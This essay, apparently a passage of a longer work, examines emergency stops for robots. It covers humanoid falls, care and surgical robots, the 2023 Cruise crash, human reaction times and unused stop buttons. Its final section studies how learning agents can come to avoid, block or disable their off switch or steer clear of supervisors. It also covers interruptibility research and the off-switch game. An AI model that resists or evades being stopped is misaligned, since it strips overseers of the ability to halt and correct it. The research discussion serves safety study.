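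Agility later added a dedicated onboard safety computer and a category 1 stop. The motors stay powered until the robot can stop gently without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told t3n that a robot needs time to reach a safe state. It might put down its load and get onto its hands and knees before switching off.

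Digit 5 can also drop to its knees without anyone pressing a button. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot does this when a person comes round a corner. Because sensors trigger the movement, this is a protective stop rather than an emergency stop.

Controlled kneeling requires the motors, battery and balance software to work, and a fault in one of these may be why someone wanted to stop the robot. A factory emergency stop is trustworthy because its circuit is separate from the control software. Kneeling weakens that separation, because a relay can cut power whatever the robot's posture but can't make the robot kneel. Amit Goel of the chip designer Nvidia told Mint that a humanoid's safety system and its functional system need to exchange information often.

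Kneeling also takes up space, so a robot that kneels instead of toppling could still bring its knee down on a toddler standing beside it. Prather and Keller note that a moving humanoid may have to recoil or shift part of its body to keep its balance, and that these movements can create hazards. Most safety standards require that a stop introduce no new hazards.

David Reger, founder of the German company Neura Robotics, told Mint that its 80-kilogram humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This should shrink the area where people are at risk, but the same weight still lands there, and anything the robot is holding still falls. A seized knee might prevent the legs from folding, and on stairs the robot might not stay where it lands.

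A wheeled base avoids most of this. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts the battery and electronics low down in the base, and its co-founder told Mint that the robot "will not fall." That is too strong for wheeled robots in general. One tips forward if it brakes harder than

a = g × b / h

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels, and h is the height of the centre of mass. With b at 0.25 metres and h at 0.5 metres, the limit is about 4.9 metres per second squared. If the robot raises a heavy box and h doubles, the limit halves, and an abrupt emergency stop could exceed it. Wheels also can't climb ordinary stairs, which is one of the reasons to build a robot with legs.

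Another approach is to make the robot small. Fox News' *Humanoid robots are getting smaller, safer and closer* describes Sprout, a soft-covered humanoid that is about 3.5 feet tall and weighs roughly 50 pounds (23 kilograms). By the same calculation as for Digit 5, a fall by Sprout releases about a tenth as much energy. But Digit 5 can repeatedly lift as much as Sprout weighs, so Sprout can't replace it in a warehouse.

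The remaining option is to keep people away, with barriers or sensors. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Claims Journal that a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls. Sensors take up less room than walls, but the robot still needs enough distance to react. Suppose a robot takes 2 seconds to detect a person and sit down, and the person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. To be seated before the person comes within 1.8 metres, roughly its own height, the robot must have them in view from 1.6 × 2 + 1.8 = 5 metres away. At a blind corner, it may not see them until they are much closer.

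### The standard for robots that balance

In a 2025 notice, the British trade body MTA set out the case for a new international standard. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the personal-care standard ISO 13482 doesn't apply in industry. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, to fill the gap. It covers such robots of any build, including humanoids, four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels.

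The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a humanoid in someone's kitchen. It also would not cover a humanoid that a human operator steers the whole time. ISO plans a second part on installing these robots in a particular workplace.

Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, the American automation trade association, said in a talk that the drafters of the standard have to deal with new hazards, such as falls after a loss of power. ZDNet Korea reported the talk in February 2026. Franklin said that the project had won formal approval in May 2025 and involved more than 120 experts from 17 countries. They were aiming to publish in about May 2028, which is quick for a standard.

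Federico Vicentini of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, who leads the ISO group, told t3n that the group wants to standardise the goal and leave the method to the designer. A robot could kneel, fold up or use a technique nobody has thought of yet. Inspectors would then need a way to tell whether a robot has reached the goal, but in 2025 Prather and Keller found no standard test for balance used as a safety function.

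In September 2026, TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reported that a committee was reviewing the draft standard and that 89 member countries would then vote on it. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. Agility plans to give its first customers early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and to sell it generally by the end of that year. On these schedules, people will be working beside Digit 5 before the standard is published.

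### Patients who depend on the robot

A carer might press the emergency stop while a care robot is lifting a patient out of bed. If the brakes close, the patient is left hanging in the robot's arms, perhaps with pressure on the chest, and the carer may not be able to move the arms. If the arms have no brakes, the patient falls. The patient is safe when a bed, a chair or the floor supports their weight. The robot needs a few more seconds of power to reach that point, and the carer needs a way to lower the arms by hand if the power fails. Powered patient hoists, which are much simpler, commonly have a manual lowering device for this.

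Prather and Keller quote a standard for assisted-living robots, IEC 63310, under which robots that help people move, apart from wearable and wheeled ones, should be able to finish their intended tasks. Finishing makes sense if the battery is failing halfway through a lift, but if the patient's arm has caught in the bed rail, finishing the lift could break the arm. The robot should instead stop lifting and hold the patient while the carer frees the arm, then lower the patient to the nearest support.

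Timing is a harder problem for Salge's care robot, which has to catch a falling person. A carer who sees it lunge at a patient may well press the button, and if the robot stops just before contact, the patient falls. Once its arms are under the patient, locking them is better than letting them go limp, but no stop setting can prevent the fall if the catch has hardly begun. The robot's maker could at least train carers to recognise the movement.

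With many surgical robots, a surgeon at a console steers instruments that enter the patient through small cuts. Stopping the arms prevents a wild movement, but it doesn't stop a blood vessel from bleeding. A frozen instrument may still be gripping tissue, and can tear it if the patient or the operating table moves. If the arms instead go limp, their weight could pull on the cuts. It is usually safest to hold the arms still while staff open the jaws and withdraw the instruments, and then to continue the operation by hand. For this, the team needs a mechanical release, conventional instruments within reach, and practice.

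Whether it is safe to stop a surgical robot can depend on the tool and the stage of the operation. If the robot is milling bone for a hip implant, stopping the cutter at once is almost always right. But if it is halfway through closing an artery, an assistant may have to control the bleeding before anyone stops the robot. A button that cuts power to every part of the robot does the same thing in both cases.

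### A car that stopped and then moved

In driverless car engineering, a "minimal risk condition" is the stable, stopped state a car should reach to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available, and that the engineering document that defines the term expressly does not cover safety. A car might meet the definition by stopping in its lane, where traffic can hit it, or by pulling over, which means driving further with whatever fault or damage it has.

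In 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, let software decide whether its cars stayed put or pulled over after a collision. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) that Cruise filed with the US road-safety regulator, the cars would pull over in many cases and stay put in others, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

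On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco was crossing against the signal when oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody on board. Cruise commissioned investigations by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, and Koopman used them to reconstruct the sequence below. Times are in seconds from the Cruise car's impact.

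| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph (35 km/h). |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead. Braking now would avoid contact, but the car speeds up slightly. |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over and drags her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). |
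| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes the software slow the car to a stop. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest with a tyre on at least one of her legs. |

She survived with serious injuries. The car had been still for about a twentieth of a second. Remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Without the wheel slip, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres).

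The collision software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which pulling over would have been reasonable. Carrier Management (2024) reports that, according to Exponent, the car drove on because of this mistake, a failure to detect where the woman was, and an error about its own position. Yet her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so Koopman attributes the accident partly to functional insufficiencies, meaning that the parts worked as built but the design couldn't cope with the situation. Koopman thinks the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before moving again.

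The right action changed within three seconds, from braking hard before the impact to staying still once the pedestrian was under the car. Even after its final stop, the car was pinning her leg. Rescuers in that situation need to be sure that the wheels won't turn, and they need a way to lift the car.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, and its update would have kept the car still that night. The US regulator, NHTSA, warned that further movement after a crash can add to injuries or cause another crash. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) describes a recall nine months later for nearly the opposite problem. It covers 1,194 Cruise vehicles that might brake without warning when a car or a cyclist approached from behind, which also raises the risk of a crash. A rule that always favoured stopping would have prevented the dragging, but it would not have protected a cyclist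 behind a car that braked unexpectedly.

### What "must have an off switch" leaves out

A law that only requires every robot to have an off switch doesn't regulate what the robot does after someone presses it. The third-generation Digit's remote stop might well have satisfied such a law. The cheapest way to comply is often to cut the power, which is the worst choice for a humanoid beside a child or a care robot holding a patient. The law would also have done little in the Cruise crash, because the car had already stopped by itself before the worst of the dragging.

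A better rule would require that pressing the button always bring the robot to a named safe state within a stated time, and that the maker test this for each task. The table gives possible entries.

| Robot and task | Safe state | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid carrying a box | Kneeling or sitting, with the box on the floor | Stop it in mid-step with the heaviest load on the steepest permitted slope. |
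| Care robot lifting a patient | The patient's weight on a bed, chair or floor | Stop it at several heights with a weighted dummy, then again with the battery disconnected. |
| Driverless car after a collision | Stationary until a person confirms that nobody is underneath | Put a dummy under the car where the sensors see it poorly. |
| Surgical robot gripping tissue | Arms still, jaws open, instruments free to withdraw | Time a surgical team as it releases and removes the instruments from a model. |

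These tests would need a different measure for balancing robots than for relays. Performance levels are based on dangerous failures per hour, but Prather and Keller argue that balance is better expressed as a success rate, because it depends on the robot's movement and surroundings, and a robot can fall even when no part has failed. If a humanoid kneels safely in 99% of stops, a fleet of 1,000, each stopped once a week, would have about 520 falls a year. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is at least 99%, a maker would need about 300 test stops in a row without a fall, and the result would hold only for the postures, loads and floors tested.

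The most serious objection to task-specific safe states is that they depend on the robot correctly identifying its task and surroundings. Cruise's software had more than one possible response and selected the wrong one. A plain power cut avoids that error because it requires no selection. Rule-makers could limit the problem by preferring safe states that require little information about the surroundings, such as staying still after any collision, and by requiring a person's approval before the robot leaves a safe state. The rule would also need a fallback for when the robot can't reach its safe state, such as a designed collapse if the battery fails.

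A general-purpose humanoid may have thousands of tasks, too many for a regulator to list. The maker could group them by who is at risk, for example by whether the robot is carrying nothing, a load or a person. Some groups may have no acceptable safe state. The draft of ISO 25785-1 leaves out the hazards of loads such as molten metal and acids, and a robot carrying acid past a school can't remove the danger by kneeling. A rule based on tested safe states would stop the maker from offering the robot for that job, but a rule that required only an off switch would allow it.

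## Can a person notice the danger and press in time?

Even a button that reliably brings a robot to a safe state does nothing until somebody presses it. That person has to notice that the robot is doing something odd, judge whether it could hurt anyone, decide to stop it, reach the button and press it. Each step takes time, and people can get stuck at any of them.

### Two metres at walking pace

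Suppose a delivery robot is rolling at 1.5 metres per second towards a child sitting on the pavement. Someone walking beside the robot takes 1.0 second from the first sign of danger to the press. The stop circuit takes another 0.1 seconds, and the brakes then slow the robot at 3 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is

d = v × (h + c) + v² / (2 × a)

where v is the speed, h the human's time, c the circuit's time and a the braking rate. The robot travels 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65 metres before the brakes act and 1.5² / 6 ≈ 0.38 metres while they slow it, or about 2.0 metres in all. If the child is closer than that when the trouble starts, the robot hits them.

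| Human's time | Stopping distance | Share due to the human |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 0.9 m | 42% |
| 0.5 s | 1.3 m | 59% |
| 1.0 s | 2.0 m | 74% |
| 2.0 s | 3.5 m | 85% |
| 5.0 s | 8.0 m | 93% |

Slowing the robot shortens its stopping distance much more than better hardware does. In the one-second case, halving the robot's speed saves 1.1 metres, because it travels less distance during the person's reaction, the circuit's delay and the braking. Halving the circuit's delay saves 7.5 centimetres. Doubling the braking rate saves 19 centimetres, but could tip over a robot with a tall load.

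The example favours the button because the person is already within reach of it. Someone 5 metres behind a robot that is moving away would have to run. At 3 metres per second, they would take 3.3 seconds to catch up, and the robot would travel another 5 metres in that time.

Pressing a stop button can seldom prevent a sudden first impact, though it may shorten what follows. In the Cruise crash of October 2023, the pedestrian entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her at about 8 metres per second. Even someone with a finger already on a stop button, reacting in half a second, would have left the car just over two metres in which to brake. The car then dragged her and came to rest about seven seconds later. That was long enough for a person to react, but a passer-by would have had to run alongside the car to reach a button on its body.

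An emergency stop helps even less when a humanoid falls. A robot the size of Digit 5 reaches the floor in little more than a second, and pressing a button can't stop the fall. When an earlier Digit collapsed at a trade fair, pressing one would not have protected anyone standing next to it.

### Reaction times in the laboratory

Researchers measured how quickly people stop a robot in the 1980s, when they wanted to know how fast an arm could safely move while a technician stood beside it to program it. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divided the human's time into perception, decision and hand movement. Perception covers both noticing a movement and recognising it as dangerous, and they put it at 0.05 to 0.2 seconds in typical conditions. For the hand they used Fitts' law, a formula from psychology for the time an aimed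 movement takes:

t = k × log₂(D / S + 0.5)

D is the distance from the hand to the button, S is the button's size, and k is roughly 0.07 to 0.12 seconds. With k at 0.1 seconds, a hand 60 centimetres from a 4-centimetre button takes about 0.4 seconds to reach it. Doubling the distance adds only 0.1 seconds, as long as the person doesn't have to take a step.

Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed only the hand movement needed to press a stop button. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 each held a mock-up of a teach pendant, the handset from which a technician programs a robot, and watched a factory robot repeat a task. When the robot moved erratically, they let go of a touch pad and hit the stop button. This took 0.11 to 0.17 seconds on average, depending on the button's size and position. Timing began when a man released the pad, so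 these figures leave out the time he took to notice the movement and decide to press. Collins sensibly recommended a one-inch button on the front of the pendant, but the gain from the larger size is tiny. It was at most 0.017 seconds faster to press than a half-inch button, in which time the delivery robot would roll 2.5 centimetres.

The whole sequence takes longer. Helander and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment in which Sugimoto and colleagues asked people to press a button that should have made a robot arm rise, but the arm came towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to press the stop. If the times followed a bell curve, about one press in forty took longer than 1.42 seconds, which is two standard deviations above the average. Pressing after 1.42 seconds instead of 0.53 would roughly double the delivery robot's stopping distance, from 1.3 to 2.7 metres.

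A safe speed has to allow for slow responses, not just the average one. Sugimoto's group estimated that a programmer's face might be 20 to 30 centimetres from the arm. At 14 centimetres per second, the arm moves just under 20 centimetres in 1.42 seconds. At 25 centimetres per second, the limit in the American standard of the time, it moves about 36 centimetres, far enough to hit the programmer. Helander and colleagues called that limit arbitrary. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, assumed the same distance and recommended at most 17 centimetres per second for robots without a dead-man switch, which stops the machine when the operator lets go.

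Helander and colleagues found in a small experiment that slowing the arm also slows people's reactions. Nine men aged 20 to 60 watched an arm move back and forth, and hit a button whenever it overshot its target. They took about 0.4 seconds to react when the arm moved at 15 centimetres per second, but only 0.25 seconds at 45, because a slow overshoot is harder to see. The faster arm still travelled further before it stopped, 10.9 centimetres against 6, so slowing the arm does make it safer, but by less than the difference in speed alone suggests.

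All these figures probably overstate how quickly people would react at work. In the overshoot experiment, the men knew that the arm would overshoot and what that would look like, had practised, and had nothing else to do. The arm overshot three times in every 20 to 30 movements, whereas real accidents are far rarer. Helander and colleagues cite a Swedish survey that counted fifteen accidents among 270 robots in two and a half years, or one per 45 robot-years. If each robot ran one cycle a minute for 2,000 hours a year, that is one accident in more than 5 million cycles. Dangerous movements that hurt nobody must be more common than accidents, but a worker can still go months without seeing one.

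### A hand over the button

A reaction time exists only if the person reacts. To model the choice, Helander and colleagues used signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a real signal from background noise. Someone watching a robot can make two kinds of mistake. A miss lets a dangerous movement continue, and a false alarm stops a safe one. When safe and dangerous movements look alike, nobody can avoid both, so each person settles, often without thinking about it, on how suspicious a movement must look before they press. In the theory's standard form, the best threshold is

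β = (1 − r) / r × C / M

where r is the share of movements that are dangerous. C is what is at stake when a movement is safe: the cost of a needless stop plus the value of letting the robot work. M is what is at stake when it is dangerous: the harm from a miss plus the value of a stop that prevents it. The person should press once what they see is β times likelier to come from a dangerous movement than from a safe one.

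If one movement in 10,000 is dangerous and M is 1,000 times C, β is about 10. Under the theory, people should then wait for fairly strong evidence before pressing, because danger is rare. If the designer cuts C to a tenth by making the stop gentler and the restart quicker, β falls to about 1, and people should press on much weaker evidence.

Helander and colleagues point to research in which people chose less extreme thresholds than the theory recommends. So people may wait for stronger signs of danger even when stopping causes little disruption and the slightest suspicion should be enough. Workplace pressure can also raise the threshold. If a supervisor wants the line to keep moving, or restarting the robot is a nuisance, workers will let more of the robot's dangerous movements continue.

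*Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) reports two such decisions that were recorded on video. Professional dancers, some wearing prostheses, improvised with robot arms in five three-day workshops. One dancer moved the first arm by hand, and a second arm copied its movements while another dancer responded to the second arm. Each arm had a team member watching it with an emergency stop button ready.

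In one improvisation, the dancer guiding the first arm had her eyes closed while her partner crouched beneath the second arm. The second arm swung down and touched the partner's back. The button holder grimaced and tensed her shoulders, her hand hovering over the button, but she didn't press it. She said afterwards that the dancer seemed to be taking the risk on purpose, and that she hadn't known whether her own discomfort was a good enough reason to shut the robot down.

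The other decision came after the team replayed a recorded movement on the wrong robot arm. A dancer was leaning back on cushions beside it, with prostheses off, and wasn't expecting to dance. For about ten seconds the people around the robot grew uneasy. The dancer drew in both arms, and the software operator made a worried noise and stood up, but nobody spoke. Then the robot arm changed direction and moved towards the dancer's legs. About two seconds later, when it was close to the dancer's left thigh, the person holding the button pressed it.

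She said sorry, and in the debriefing she recalled thinking that she hadn't pressed the button properly and worrying that she might have stopped the robot while the dancer was having a great time. She took two seconds, about four times the average in Sugimoto's experiment, although her hand had been poised over the button all along.

Two episodes from an artistic project suggest that people spend time deciding whether a movement is wrong, though they can't establish how often people hesitate. In the laboratory, any movement past the target counted as wrong, but in the workshop nobody had defined a wrong movement, and one participant remarked that different people would have different stopping points. Benford and colleagues suggest practising with the button in advance to learn how it feels. The team also discussed whether an expert in robots or an expert in dance should hold it. A passer-by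 who meets a delivery robot for the first time has neither the practice nor the expertise.

### Twenty-two minutes at Davis station

An escalator's emergency stop avoids most of these difficulties because the machine does only one thing, anyone may stop it, and stopping it is usually harmless.

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter, fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. The steps caught his clothes, and his shirt tightened around his throat. More than a dozen people passed him in the next 22 minutes, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026). Two briefly tried to help, but none of the passersby pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

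Not everyone who was there was indifferent. In *The Law of Stop*, law professor Perez (2026) notes that two riders pulled at McCluskey before moving on. They had seen that something was wrong and were willing to act, but they didn't reach for the button. Perez also cites a study of security footage from several countries, which found that at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. Some of the people at Davis station were on the staircase beside the escalator and may not have understood what they were seeing.

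Other people in the area did use the button that year. In June, passers-by in neighbouring Cambridge stopped an escalator that had caught someone's loose clothing, and rescuers freed the person unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). In July, the Davis station escalator trapped a second rider. This time somebody stopped it within about two minutes, Perez reports. According to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), the person just ahead stopped it, and the rider had a hand injury.

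Between the two accidents at Davis station, the transit authority had run a campaign reminding riders to press the button. The campaign may explain the different outcome, but so may the news coverage of McCluskey's death, or the fact that the second rider fell directly behind somebody. The legally required sign had not been enough in February. A delivery robot's button would be harder to find than an escalator's, because many people would be looking for it on a machine they had never stood next to before.

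Trained people with clear instructions also fail to stop. When a landing approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high, pilots are supposed to abandon it, climb away and try again. According to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation project cited by Perez, they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Most of the others presumably end in an ordinary landing, which makes the next unstable approach seem less alarming. The industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

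### Stops in the incident record

Perez also looked for stops in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently reviewed 1,400 incidents under Perez's instructions and recorded what had stopped the system in each, if anything, and whether a stop had been feasible. After Perez removed cases where the AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained. In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system. The rest came from companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers.

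The overall rate means little for robots, because most of the incidents involve harms such as deepfakes, defamation and biased classification. The figures for physical harm are more relevant. In 64 physical-harm incidents, a stop was possible in principle but didn't exist. Technical capacity was missing in 51 of them and legal authority in 13. Across all types of harm, legal authority was missing more often, in 506 cases compared with 126 for technical capacity.

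This is only weak support for a rule that makes manufacturers install buttons. Of the 51 technical gaps, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Another 15 involved vehicles, and only 9 involved robots. The missing technology was not always a button. In one of the robot cases, from 2016, a security robot patrolling a Silicon Valley shopping mall scraped and bruised a small child in a collision, then resumed its patrol. Perez classes the gap as technical because the robot lacked real-time hazard detection. Such detection would trigger a protective stop, while a bystander's button could at most have shortened the contact.

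In a further 340 incidents of all kinds, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. Perez's count includes stops that meant invoking a legal power rather than pressing a button, but it still suggests that unused stops are common well beyond escalators and cockpits.

Perez gives several reasons for caution. The database contains only reported incidents, and a stop that quietly prevents an injury is unlikely to make the news, so the low rate of stopping is partly a result of which incidents get reported. In about 80% of the retained incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez personally resolved the disagreements over physical harm. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, deliberately choosing hard ones, and found that five needed correcting.

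The comparison of technical and legal gaps is even less reliable. There is no measure of how often the models agreed on this distinction, and Perez's preregistered plan did not include the breakdown by type of harm. Only nine of the technical gaps involve robots, so a few different coding decisions could considerably change the result for robots.

### When should anyone press?

The button holder's doubts in the dance workshop resemble an objection that Arnold and Scheutz raised in *The “big red button” is too late* (2018). They were responding to Orseau and Armstrong, and to others who had worked on keeping an AI system from interfering with its own off switch. Arnold and Scheutz granted, for the sake of argument, that these methods work, but objected that the proposals don't specify what the system must do before someone presses the button. If the operator waits until the system is behaving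 badly, some of the damage has already happened. To act sooner, the operator needs some way to see the harm coming, which a button doesn't provide. The proposals also leave open how much risk would justify a shutdown.

This objection is strongest against machines whose faults develop slowly. A care robot that learns from experience might handle a patient slightly more roughly each week, without a carer seeing an emergency on any particular day. The objection is weaker against a robot pushing someone along a pavement, since a stranger can tell at once that this is wrong. The manufacturer could also supply part of the missing trigger, such as a label telling people to press the button if the robot is touching someone who can't get away, so that nobody has to work out what the robot was meant to be doing. The Davis station example suggests that even a trigger this clear won't always be enough.

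Arnold and Scheutz accept the button as "just one form of back-up", and want developers to keep testing a system throughout its working life so that they find faults before anyone has to press the button. For robots, this fits the factory standards, which already rank the emergency stop below guards and sensors.

Testing can't replace the backup, though, because not every danger starts with a fault in the robot's decisions. When the arm in the workshop moved towards the dancer's legs, it was accurately repeating a recorded movement. Someone had mistakenly played the recording on the wrong arm, and the button stopped the arm.

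## Does being stopped teach a learning robot the wrong lesson?

The arm in the dance workshop was replaying a recording, so stopping it could not change how it moved the next day. But each stop may affect how a robot that learns from experience behaves later.

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions and receives a score, called the reward, for how well they turn out. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the behaviour that earns the most reward in total. A stopped robot usually earns no reward, so it may learn to avoid whatever tends to come before a stop. If people often stop a delivery robot on a busy square, it might start taking back streets, or keep away from the attendant who presses the button most.

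A robot can learn to avoid being stopped without wanting to survive. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, describe how this could begin by chance. A robot trying random actions happens to block the way to its stop button, so it runs for longer than usual and collects more reward. That makes it more likely to block the button again.

### A robot that stays in because of the rain

Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot with two jobs. Sorting boxes indoors earns a reward of 0.6, and carrying boxes in from outside earns 1 because it matters more. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the trip earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, so a robot that maximises reward will stay inside and sort boxes.

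The robot has learned something true, but its designers never meant the stops to count as part of the job. Whether the lesson is wrong depends partly on what happens next. If the owner builds a roof over the yard, a robot that disregarded the stops will already be doing the right job. If the rain and the stops continue, that robot will get 0.1 less reward per job than one that learned from them.

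Interruptibility is the property of a learning system that being stopped gives it no reason to avoid or resist later stops. Orseau and Armstrong's version, safe interruptibility, requires the system to learn whatever behaviour would be best if nobody ever stopped it again. They treat a stop as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour and not as an event in the world around it. The probability that the robot takes action a is then

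θ × I × π_stop(a) + (1 − θ × I) × π(a)

where π is the behaviour the robot has learned and π_stop is the behaviour that a stop imposes, such as standing still. I expresses whether the current situation calls for a stop, and θ limits the probability that the stop takes effect. The system is safely interruptible if, for any I and π_stop, θ can rise to 1 on some schedule while π becomes as good as the best behaviour in a world without stops.

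While θ is below 1, the robot sometimes ignores a stop, because otherwise it might never find out what lies beyond the point where people always stop it. On one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, a robot could have a one-in-10 chance of ignoring a stop on its hundredth visit to a situation and a one-in-100 chance on its ten-thousandth. A real emergency stop couldn't follow such a schedule, because it has to work every time. With a button that always works, the proof no longer guarantees that the robot learns the best behaviour everywhere. For example, a robot that people always stop at the kerb may never learn to cross the road, but this is a tolerable loss.

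A more serious drawback is that a robot has no reason to prepare for a stop if it acts as if nobody will ever stop it again. A humanoid might carry a box in a posture from which it can't kneel safely. Orseau and Armstrong raised a similar problem with a robot that is stopped at the same time every night and should leave its work in good order first. They thought this might need a completely different solution.

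### Why Q-learning ignores stops and Sarsa doesn't

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

In both, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the next action, a′, Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes.

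Suppose the warehouse robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and being switched off is worth 0. Q-learning uses the 1 even if someone then stops the robot. Sarsa uses 1 on dry days and 0 on wet days, when the robot is stopped, which averages 0.5. Ignoring the discount factor γ, the robot learns to go outside under Q-learning but to stay in under Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change, so that the update after a stop uses an action drawn from the robot's own learned behaviour instead of the one the stop imposed.

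*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) attributes the difference to Sarsa learning "on-policy", meaning that it evaluates the behaviour it is following. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this explanation fails, because a repaired Sarsa ignores stops even though it is still on-policy. Whether an algorithm ignores stops depends on the target of its updates.

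Langlois and Everitt also found a drawback to ignoring stops. In one simulated world, an off switch could interrupt the learner on its way to a goal. In another, the learner could pick up a bottle of whisky, which earned a little reward but made its later moves erratic. Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa left the off switch alone but picked up the whisky, while standard Sarsa and an evolution strategy, a method that keeps whichever variations earn the most, avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. An algorithm that ignores interference with its actions also ignores damage that has the same effect, such as a worn joint that no longer follows commands.

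A designer can sometimes get a robot to learn from damage but not from stops by recording the two differently. Q-learning ignores a stop only if the stop is recorded as the action taken. Suppose a relay cuts the motors while the log still records the action as "carry box". In the data, carrying a box then fails half the time, and the robot learns to stay indoors after all. The safety circuit should therefore report each stop to the learning software, but the software should not be able to influence the circuit. In a fleet that pools its data, a mislabelled stop could affect every robot. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the theory to several agents learning together.

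### Stops as lessons

Much recent robotics research takes the opposite approach and uses human interventions to teach the robot. *Res-HIL* (2026) penalises the last few steps before a person takes over, with the heaviest penalty on the final one. *UniIntervene* (2026) includes a cost for each intervention in the robot's objective. There is good reason to do this, because a robot that someone stops from driving at a child should learn not to drive at children.

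A stop doesn't show a robot which part of its behaviour was wrong. *MILE* (2025) describes an earlier method that gives a negative reward at each intervention and zero everywhere else. Under that rule, a robot can get a perfect score by staying away from anyone who might intervene. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies this problem using emergency stops. It points out that in a landing task, a policy can avoid being stopped either by landing well or by staying away from the ground.

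This matters less for an arm bolted to a laboratory bench, which can't move away from its supervisor. A delivery robot can choose its route, and that affects who can stop it. Its developers would do better to penalise the danger itself, such as passing within half a metre of a child at speed, whether or not anyone pressed the button. They would need sensors to detect the danger or people to review recordings, either of which would cost more than counting button presses.

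Riedl and Harrison propose a different remedy, in which a stopped robot's learning program continues in a simulation and so loses no reward.

### The off-switch game

Another approach is to give the robot a reason to accept being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims to benefit a human but is unsure what the human wants. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing its plan and letting the human allow it or switch the robot off.

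For example, a household robot is about to throw away a pile of papers. With probability 0.6, this is worth 10 to the owner, but with probability 0.4, the pile contains something important and throwing it away is worth −20. Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the owner always judges correctly, letting the owner decide yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the owner allows the good action and stops the bad one.

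Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a human who always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. But people make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, give a general formula for this. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring yields

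0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This is better than switching off only while e is below 6/14, or about 0.43. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes, as the table shows.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring is best while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 0.43 |
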